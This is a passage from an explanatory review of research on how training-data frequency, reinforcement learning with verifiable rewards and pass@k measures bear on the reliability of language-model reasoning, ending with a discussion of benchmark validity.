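| Input | encoding ordinary sentences or scrambled ones in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4's mistakes also fit the explanation. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences, so that one included the phrase "a bridge of their owl". When GPT-4 decoded this sentence from rot-13, it wrote "own" instead of "owl". Both models produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

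With a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers were often unrelated to the input. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Correcting an answer would have taken 68 single-letter edits on average, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. So GPT-4 seems to have had a working but biased method for rot-13, and no working method for a shift of 10 when it had to answer directly.

### Whether rare items are just harder

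In the earlier paper *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B. Its training corpus is public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. They compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth. But small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so a difference in accuracy may not be due to frequency alone.

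With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J multiplied correctly 36% of the time, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. For addition, average accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. There was almost no gap when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. The size of the numbers can't explain all the differences in accuracy, because accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points. Still, much of the 78-point gap could exist because common numbers are easier to multiply.

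McCoy and colleagues controlled for this better in a counting task. They picked numbers at least twice as common in text as a close neighbour, and compared lists of those lengths with lists one or two items longer or shorter. The average length was the same in both groups, but accuracy was much higher when the answer was a common number. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters and 17% of the time when it had 29, even though counting to 30 is no easier.

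The 97% is not good evidence that GPT-4 could count to 30, either. A model that answered "30" for every list of about that length would score 100% on lists of 30 items and 0% on lists of 29. A bias towards likely answers can raise scores when the correct answer is common, as well as lower them when it is rare.

Sorting provides another control. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order 80% of the time and in reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. But ascending and descending order appear there about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%. So the need to reverse an order does not by itself explain the lower score on words.

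In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) separated rarity from difficulty most directly. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single words one letter at a time, using all 25 shifts. A system that had only memorised common cases should do much better at a shift of 13 than at other shifts. One that followed the rule but sometimes made mistakes should do worse as the shift grew, because it would have to count through more letters. It might improve again near 25, since moving one letter forwards is the same as moving 25 back.

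All three models showed both patterns and an effect of output probability. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew and recovered towards 25, but it also jumped at 13. The amount of counting required doesn't explain this jump, because a shift of 13 takes the most counting and so should be the hardest.

GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the decoded word was. All the words had seven letters and split into two tokens, so neither length nor the number of tokens explains the difference. If errors on each letter were independent, these figures would mean 82% and 95% accuracy per letter. A moderate bias on each step can therefore greatly change accuracy on the whole answer.

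GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model had the core abilities the task needed, and describe its reasoning as partly memorisation and partly a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning. But the number task also doesn't require recalling where each letter comes in the alphabet, so it may remove other obstacles besides the bias towards likely words.

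The comparison is also difficult because the developers of most leading models keep their training data secret. McCoy and colleagues had to use public collections of text as stand-ins for GPT-4's data. In one of these, C4, rot-13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mixture of forums and tutorials. This explanation is reasonable, but if researchers can blame any mismatch on the stand-in, the prediction that models do better on what is common in their training data becomes hard to refute.

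How difficult people find a task can also be a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that scaling up models and training them to follow instructions had not removed their failures on items that people find easy. Rarity in the training data may explain some of these failures, as it seems to for a shift of 2. But the models they tested are several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

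### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test of whether reinforcement learning on reasoning problems would remove these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview version of o1 on some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did far better overall than earlier models, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

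That range of 45 points is wider than GPT-4's 38, possibly in part because GPT-4's scores were closer to zero and had less room to fall. o1's training had raised accuracy at every level of probability without narrowing the range.

The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For instance, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But scores this high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was much more accurate at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the answers were less likely.

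Even where accuracy was nearly the same, o1 sometimes used more reasoning tokens on the rare version of a task. It used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and it tended to use more when the answer was unlikely. The extra tokens make these answers more expensive, which accuracy scores don't show.

There is less evidence on later reasoning models. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared how well models decode Caesar ciphers of ordinary English and of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 100% of the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded none of the nonsense. It often rechecked its answer because the result wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before giving a final one.

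QwQ's failure illustrates a possibility that McCoy and colleagues had raised about o1. A reasoning model can be biased towards likely text both when it writes an answer and when it judges whether that answer is plausible. Longer reasoning could then add a second source of bias while it corrects the first. Musawi and Lu also tried DeepSeek-R1 on one pair of nonsense words. It decoded them correctly, although it too questioned the result. It failed all five attempts to encode them.

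Newer results suggest that the effect of task frequency has almost disappeared for ordinary shift ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper on writing better prompts, includes a test with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 98.4% right at its highest reasoning setting, with ten errors out of 625. Even if all ten errors were on the 22 less common shifts, its accuracy on those shifts would be above 98%.

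All of these words came from the most likely group, where o1 had already shown no difference between common and rare shifts, so the result doesn't measure performance on unlikely answers. We still don't know whether accuracy depends less on how probable the answer is in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Finding out would take a test like the one on o1 with nonsense or scrambled text.

Answer format affected accuracy more than frequency did in this test. Under another prompt, o3-mini had to choose a strategy first, and its accuracy at the same setting fell to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format.

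### Tracing answers to documents

Counting how often "rot-13" or "24" appears doesn't show which documents a model learned from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influenced a model's answers. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, while those for simple mathematical questions tended to show how to solve problems of the same kind.

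If that is right, how often a particular problem appears in the training data should matter less for reasoning than how often its method appears. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the frequency of particular items, using OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They counted exact mentions of people, places and other entities in that data, then wrote multiple-choice questions about the most common entities and about ones that appeared exactly once. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

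| | 7B model, common | 7B model, one mention | 32B model, common | 32B model, one mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 54% | 92% | 68% |
| Runs giving the most common answer | 93% | 74% | 97% | 82% |

The second row shows consistency. Both models were less consistent, as well as less accurate, on rare entities. Both gaps were smaller for the larger model.

Ye and colleagues also compared how well models solved school mathematics problems from their training data and test problems from the same collection, GSM8K. The 7B model solved 80% of the training problems and 74% of the test problems, while the 32B model solved 90% and 88%. With about 1,300 problems in each set, the 32B model's two-point difference is close to the margin of error. Having seen a particular problem therefore mattered much less than having read about a particular entity. This agrees with Ruis and colleagues'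 findings, since both sets of problems require the same methods, and the models had been trained on many examples of those methods.

The comparison is rough because only the factual questions, not the mathematics problems, came with answer options. Counting exact mentions also misses paraphrases, so an entity with one recorded mention may have appeared elsewhere under another name.

Another *LUMOS* comparison needs more caution. The 32B model scored 80% to 83% on facts from its training data and 44% on events after its release. But Ye and colleagues had removed every question about recent events that any of the three models answered correctly in an open-ended version, even once in 11 attempts. They did this to exclude facts the models might have picked up earlier, and they acknowledge that it favours questions the models fail. A gap remained without the filter, though its size varied. A model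 may also reason well without knowing about recent events.

### Languages invented for the test

If a model's success depended entirely on familiar text, it should fail when familiar patterns point to the wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by giving models rules for invented languages. The rules were written in ordinary English, without examples, and described features that are rare or unknown in real languages. To follow the rules, a model had to write text of a kind it had rarely or never seen.

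They argued against the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything language models do. They ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen 50 times on each rule. For every rule, at least one model or setting showed clear signs of following it, and for most rules, most of them did. Some outputs matched a complex translation key exactly.

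This counts against the strong view, because copying surface patterns would usually have led to the wrong output. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because Zimmerman and colleagues looked mainly for outputs that moved in the direction the rule required, a lower standard than getting the answer right every time. They describe the result as an existence proof and report that likely-sounding text still strongly influenced what the models wrote. Because the invented languages were all designed to be unfamiliar, the experiment also doesn't show how quickly success falls as a task becomes less familiar.

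### What a smooth slope would show

If accuracy rises smoothly with the probability of the answer, reliability comes in degrees across problems, and someone who knew the training text could partly predict it. A model with a general method can also show this pattern. In each row of the earlier table, the method works equally well for every answer, yet success in the second row ranges from 9% to 99.9%, entirely because of the bias towards likely text.

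A model that has a sound method but biased output should make different mistakes from a model that lacks the method. Its wrong answers should be more probable strings close to the right one, such as "own" for "owl", and its performance should recover when it can express the method in some other way. Musawi and Lu found a case of this when they asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher along with its answer. Every program worked, for every shift and both kinds of text, but GPT-4o's own answers were worse on nonsense words.

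Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the program. They may be right, but a memorised program still contains the general rule. GPT-4o lacked a dependable way of carrying out that rule in its own text. However, if reasoning with a rule means applying it regardless of content, a model with this bias isn't reasoning with the rule, even if it can state it.

A smooth slope also doesn't show that success on any single problem comes in degrees. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, and Prabhakar and colleagues did the same and ran each test only once. Their curves average over many words or sentences, so GPT-4 could have been certain to succeed on some and certain to fail on the rest. The repeated runs in *LUMOS* are better evidence, since answers about rare entities varied more from run to run, but those questions tested factual knowledge rather than reasoning.

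These studies also cannot fully establish that frequency causes success. Common tasks differ from rare ones in more ways than researchers can control for, and even with public training data, researchers can only compare the frequencies that happen to occur. To test causation directly, they have to set the frequencies themselves by choosing what a model trains on.

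## Experiments that change how a model is trained

In a training experiment, researchers start with two copies of the same model, change one thing about the data or procedure used to train one copy, and compare the results. If the copies then differ by more than chance would produce, the change caused the difference. For the same reason, a randomised trial can show that a drug works when a survey of patients can't.

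It is hard to change only one aspect of a model's training. Adding examples of a task also adds training steps, unless researchers remove other data to make room. Pretraining a large model is too expensive to repeat many times, so the best-controlled experiments use very small models.

### How much exposure a skill needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained transformers with 100 million parameters only on machine-generated arithmetic problems. A program first creates a network of quantities, each calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It then writes the network out as a story, for instance about animals in a zoo or schools in a city. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same network can appear in different stories. The program has the correct value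 of every intermediate quantity, so it can check a model's steps. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

One experiment pretrained models on problems set in two kinds of story. Problems in story A had 2 to 20 operations, while those in story B had only two, and the share of story B examples differed from model to model. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning, half of it on story B problems with up to 20 operations.

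Models did not learn to solve story B problems when story B made up none or only 0.1% of their pretraining data. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning rewarded right answers without showing any solutions, so these models must have solved story B problems by applying the longer methods they had practised in story A. On problems with up to 10 operations, their correct solutions mostly had the same structure as solutions from story A, while on longer problems more of the structures were new. Although 1% is a small share of the training data, it was still 100 million tokens if the percentages are shares of tokens.

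Reinforcement learning can turn a gradual difference in skill into a sharp contrast in results, so the contrast between 0.1% and 1% may not show that the skill is all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer in the group fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. With groups of six, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt gets at least one right answer for 47% of problems, but a model with a 0.1% chance does so for only 0.6%. The first model soon improves and then gets more right answers to learn from, while the second barely improves.

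### Reliability that rises with practice

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied exposure in finer steps. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added a puzzle task in which the solver works out which floor of a tower each person lives on, using clues such as "Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella". An answer counts as correct only if every person is on the right floor.

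A program wrote about 800,000 worked solutions to puzzles. Song and colleagues mixed different amounts of these solutions into the training batches over roughly the last fifth of pretraining and left the ordinary text unchanged. They then tested each model on new puzzles of the same kinds, with 64 attempts per puzzle. The last column below shows what pass@16 would be if a model had the same chance of success on every puzzle.

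| Tokens of worked solutions | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@16 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 133 million | 0.9% | 12% | 14% |
| 267 million | 7.2% | 56% | 70% |
| 534 million | 16.7% | 80% | 95% |
| 1.07 billion | 35.6% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2.14 billion | 52.0% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each model could always solve some puzzles and never solve the rest, its pass@16 would equal its pass@1. The measured values are much closer to the last column. More practice therefore gradually raised the chance of success on most puzzles, instead of turning puzzles one by one from never solved to always solved. Here the probability of solving a single problem comes in degrees, set by the amount of training on the task.

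The models trained on more worked solutions also trained on more tokens in total. But extra computation alone is unlikely to explain their better results, because training on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text left the model's score at zero. The corpus of worked solutions held only 510 million tokens, so the two largest amounts repeated the same solutions two and four times.

Practice on the worked solutions transferred poorly to new combinations of familiar phrases. The solutions included phrases like "Ava's best friend" and "the person on the highest floor", but never combined them into phrases like "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". Song and colleagues also trained some models on the worked solutions during mid-training, a separate stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. One of these models solved 87.0% of puzzles with familiar phrases and 1.9% of puzzles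 of the same size with the new combinations.

The 1.9% success rate could mean that the model had no general way of resolving nested phrases, but it could also mean that the model had a weak, unreliable version of the skill. Each of these puzzles needed two to four of the new combinations. If those were the only added difficulty and the mistakes were independent, the model would have got each combination right between 15% and 38% of the time.

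### What reinforcement learning added

Song and colleagues next gave this model reinforcement learning on puzzles that included the new combinations, rewarding only the final answer. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy on them rose from 1.9% to 24.5%, and its pass@16 rose from 12.8% to 73.5%. In a longer version, they added puzzles with 10 and 11 people, then tested the model on puzzles with 12, which it had never seen in training. It had failed all 65,536 attempts at the 12-person puzzles before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, its accuracy was 5.6% and its pass@16 was 35.9%.

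Zhang and colleagues studied when reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever problems they used for reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve. Much easier or much harder training problems didn't have this effect.

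Zhang and colleagues take the result on familiar problems to mean that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability there. Their design guaranteed a result like this, because they had pretrained the model until its pass@128 on those problems was close to 100%, which left almost no room for improvement.

They also tested mid-training on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, dividing a fixed amount of computation between this and reinforcement learning. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, with 15 to 20 operations, the combination did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. Spending most of the computation on reinforcement learning gave the best results on these problems, but spending only a fifth on it gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A developer who wants dependable results on problems like those in the training data would therefore divide the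 computation differently from one who wants to solve harder problems.

A model's accuracy partway through training may not predict its final accuracy. When Song and colleagues doubled mid-training from two passes over the worked solutions to four, accuracy on familiar phrases rose from 87.0% to 90.7%. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained for four passes solved 15.2% of the puzzles with new combinations, while the model trained for two solved 24.5%. They also found that the best models with worked solutions mixed into pretraining and reinforcement learning finished ahead of the best model with a separate mid-training stage, even though the separate stage had given higher accuracy at first. However, they tried many more mixtures than separate-stage recipes, so the mixtures had more chances to produce a high score by luck.

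### Before and after RLVR

Public models with billions of parameters are already pretrained, but researchers can still compare a model before and after RLVR. Since the two versions share everything up to that point, any difference between them must come from the later training as a whole.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues ran RLVR themselves, the share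 of training problems solved on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

An invented test of four problems shows how both can happen at once.

| Problem | Success probability before | Success probability after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
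| 2 | 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| Average | 24% | 50% | nearly 100% | 75% |

Before training, the model could already be relied on to solve each of the first three problems at least once in 100 attempts, so its large gains on them add nothing to pass@100. The loss on the fourth problem reduces accuracy only slightly but reduces pass@100 by nearly a quarter. Pass^5 rises from under 1% to 28%.

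Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. On Minerva, it increased both the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model nearly always solved and the number it never solved, while reducing the number it solved occasionally. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. In contrast, a model trained by distillation to imitate a stronger one stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

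If this reading is right, RLVR trains almost nothing but reliability. Whether it also adds ability depends partly on how ability is defined. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts and the trained model solves it 60% of the time. The base model's pass@1000 on that problem is 86%, so on Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* requires the success probability to exceed a threshold, so under its definition the base model lacked the capability and RLVR added it. One problem with Yue and colleagues' measure is that even UNIFORM, the random model from the first section, gets any short answer right given enough attempts. They acknowledge this in principle and reply that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts.

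### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A base model with hundreds of attempts at a problem has many chances to reach the right number by a bad argument. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which requires a sound chain of thought as well as a correct answer. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@K, as usual, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025.

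The trained model had little advantage on two easier sets of problems and none on Minerva. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the positive result rests on a small sample. It also depends on the marker, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The marker may therefore be biased toward solutions written in that style. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the results, and examined some of the hardest cases by hand.

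Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, choosing problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. In school mathematics, they read solutions to 25 such problems for each model. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are too small to contradict Wen and colleagues, but they show that base models sometimes solve hard problems by valid reasoning.

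Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone could improve the reasoning. Let *c* be the chance that a model's reasoning on a problem is sound, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is *c*α + (1 − *c*)β. Compared with this average, the expected rewards are

- for sound reasoning: (1 − *c*)(α − β) above it
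- for faulty reasoning: *c*(α − β) below it

GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the average, so it favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. With *c* = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, the mean reward is 0.26. Sound reasoning averages 0.64 above that, and faulty reasoning averages 0.16 below it.

The argument assumes a large group of answers. A small group may not include a rare sound solution, and training can't reward a solution that doesn't appear. On some problems, a shortcut may also reach the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, and training would then favour the shortcut. When Wen and colleagues repeated the RLVR training, accuracy on the easier training problems approached 100%, but a substantial share of the correct answers still relied on faulty reasoning.

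### Token limits and small samples

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the point where the two models' curves cross depends on the token limit. Unfinished answers usually count as wrong, and base and trained models reach the limit at different rates, so the choice of limit affects the comparison. Yang tested this on 1,000 problems with DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR.

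| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Trained model's lead at pass@1 | Does the base model overtake it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | no |
| about 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | apparently, but within chance |
| about 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | yes |

Well over half of the trained model's lead at the lowest token limit disappeared when both models had a higher limit. RLVR had taught the model to finish sooner, which is useful but isn't better reasoning. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens cut off trained models more often than the base model, and they did worse than the base model at every number of attempts. At 8,000 tokens they did better on a single attempt, and there was no statistical support for the base model overtaking them with more attempts.

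Yang also asked whether published crossings could be due to chance. The scores at 60 and 61 attempts come from nearly the same data, so a separate margin of error at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test uses a margin of error that covers the whole curve, and requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models at the usual limits, only one passed, and only narrowly.

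Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves crossed, but only one crossing passed the test. The three that didn't pass are weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because a test of this size often misses small effects. In Yang's simulations based on another model, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would have detected a real loss only 21% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts, since a loss that affects only a few problems in a hundred is easy to miss in a small set.

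For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not appear in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. The base model overtook both 1.5-billion-parameter models somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but did not clearly overtake either 7-billion-parameter model. DeepScaleR scored 7.6 points above the base model at one attempt and 2.0 points below it at 128. So the crossing occurs for some models but is not a general result of RLVR. These results don't show that size explains the difference, because the larger models were also trained differently.

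### How training loses a solution

Yang found that RLVR can help with one problem and hurt with another, even when the base model solved both equally often. One might instead expect it to help with problems the base model solves fairly often and hurt with those it rarely solves. The base model solved each of two AIME problems on 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, the resulting model, ProRL, solved one of them on 105 of 128 attempts and the other on none. Both halves of the 128 attempts showed the same split, so the result was not luck.

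The textbook form of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, can't explain why some problems get harder after training. In theory, it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, so none should get harder. In Yang's analysis, training also makes a model's likely outputs even more likely, whether they are right or wrong. Whether a problem gets easier or harder then depends on how its wrong answers are distributed.

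A model might get each of two problems right 10% of the time. On the first, all its wrong answers are the same. On the second, they are spread evenly over 90 different answers, at 1% each. Suppose training squares every answer's probability, multiplies the right answer's result by five as a reward, and rescales the total to 100%. The right answer's probability then falls to 6% on the first problem and rises to 85% on the second. It falls on the first because the squaring favors the single wrong answer more than the reward favors the right one.

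The problems that the trained models could no longer solve fit this account. Among the problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the trained model was typically two to seven times as likely to solve the ones it still could. But it never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and these accounted for the whole loss at large numbers of attempts. The base model's errors on these problems had varied from run to run, whereas the trained model nearly always finished its answer properly and kept reaching the same wrong result, often the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, it still failed on most of these problems.

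Yang also trained several copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A copy trained to imitate written solutions stayed ahead throughout, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. Because all the copies started from the same model, this is good evidence that the kind of training caused the loss, rather than a peculiarity of the base model.

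### Training for reliability

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains for average accuracy, which gives a one-point gain in the success probability *p* the same weight on every problem. A developer could choose a different target. The weight a target gives to a small gain in *p* is the target's derivative with respect to *p*.

| Target | Weight at *p* = 10% | Weight at *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy, *p* | 1 | 1 |
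| pass^5, *p*⁵ | 0.0005 | 3.3 |
| pass@5, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ | 3.3 | 0.0005 |
| logarithm of *p* | 10 | 1.1 |

Training for pass^5 would concentrate on problems that the model already solves most of the time and almost ignore the rest. Training on the logarithm of *p* instead gives the most weight to problems that the model rarely solves. Song and colleagues used a method of this second kind, MaxRL, for most of their experiments. In practice, MaxRL divides the reward for a right answer by the share of attempts that succeeded, so a single success in 16 attempts counts 16 times as much as each success when all the attempts succeed. This may partly explain why pass@16 rose so much in their puzzle experiments.

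In a model with 760 million parameters trained on the same mixture of data, ordinary reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in mathematics, while MaxRL gave a higher pass@16. MaxRL's advantage in pass@16 persisted when the mixture changed. The choice of training objective can therefore shift a model between dependable success on fewer problems and occasional success on more of them. Mixing ordinary mid-training text into reinforcement learning had a similar but weaker effect. Pass@16 was highest with the largest proportions of this text, and accuracy was slightly lower.

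Another way to train for reliability is to reward the steps as well as the answer. On their arithmetic problems, Zhang and colleagues gave 20% of the reward for the final answer and 80% for the share of correct steps. Including the steps raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It also reduced errors in the structure of the solutions, so the model relied less on shortcuts. The problems were generated by a program, which could therefore check each step. For most real problems, the checker would have to be another model, which would have the same weaknesses as the marker that Wen and colleagues used.

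Dong and colleagues came closest to training for reliability itself when they raised a small model's reliable@10 by training it on related instructions. Each of these methods improved a different part of reliability.

### Which effects hold at which size

The evidence is strongest for small models, where researchers controlled everything the model saw.

| Effect of training | Models that show it |
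|---|---|
| More practice gradually raises the success probability on familiar problems | 124 million parameters, artificial puzzles |
| Reinforcement learning needs some earlier exposure to build on | 100 million parameters, artificial arithmetic |
| The choice of target trades accuracy against pass@k | 760 million parameters, mathematics |
| RLVR raises the average success probability | up to 32 billion parameters, mathematics and code |
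| RLVR makes some solvable problems unsolvable in practice | 1.5 billion parameters; unclear for larger models |

The first two effects may not carry over unchanged to large models. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens has probably seen some version of most basic skills, so a complete lack of exposure may be rare. It also learns thousands of tasks together, and practice on one could help or interfere with another. The comparisons before and after RLVR involve larger models and real problems, but most show only the effect of a whole training run, so they can't identify which part of the training mattered.

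These results don't establish the stronger claim that someone who knew a model's training could predict its success probabilities. Yang's two AIME problems show that even the base model's exact success rate on a problem can be a poor guide to the rate after RLVR. The distribution of the base model's wrong answers might predict more. We also don't know whether a second run with the same data would make the model lose the ability to solve the same problems. Song and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with different random choices, but both runs began from the same pretrained weights and they reported averages. Their results therefore aren't the test described in the first section, which needs models that differ only in their random starting weights.

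## What the scores can be taken to measure

Predicting a model's success probabilities from its training is useful only if tests measure those probabilities well and their problems test reasoning. A wrong answer key, a leaked answer or an awkward output format can change a model's score without changing its reasoning. Psychologists have dealt with similar difficulties for about a century, and some AI researchers now borrow their methods.

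### A reliable test and a reliable system

In testing, "reliability" usually describes the test. A reliable test gives about the same score when repeated on the same system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable even though every reading is wrong.

More exactly, test reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems tested:

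test reliability = variance between systems / (variance between systems + error variance)

Suppose the true accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the test's reliability is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same test would have a reliability of 0.5. Test reliability depends on which models are tested. It also rises with the number of questions. A 50-question test with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 if lengthened to 100 similar questions, and 0.94 with 200.

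A test can be reliable even if the systems that take it are not. System B from the first section, which solves every problem half the time, would get nearly the same total each time it took a long test.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and neither kind of reliability guarantees it. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark could reliably measure which models saw its questions during training.

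### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well benchmark designers justify their claims. Twenty-nine reviewers read 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, all published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of them.

| What the papers did | Share |
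|---|---|
| Defined the property they claimed to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even where a paper gave a definition, the reviewers judged it contested in 47.8% of cases. Designers also often chose problems because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME may therefore not show how well it does the same mathematics with larger numbers.

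Many benchmarks test other skills besides the one they are meant to measure. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and a single score can't show which of these failed. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 6 × 12 − 20 for the seedling problem, and having the scoring program work it out, so that arithmetic slips don't lower the score. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

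The review counts what designers reported, so it can't show how misleading any particular score is. A benchmark may measure reasoning well even if its designers never argued that it does. Two reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale corrected for chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

### Defining reasoning by its relations

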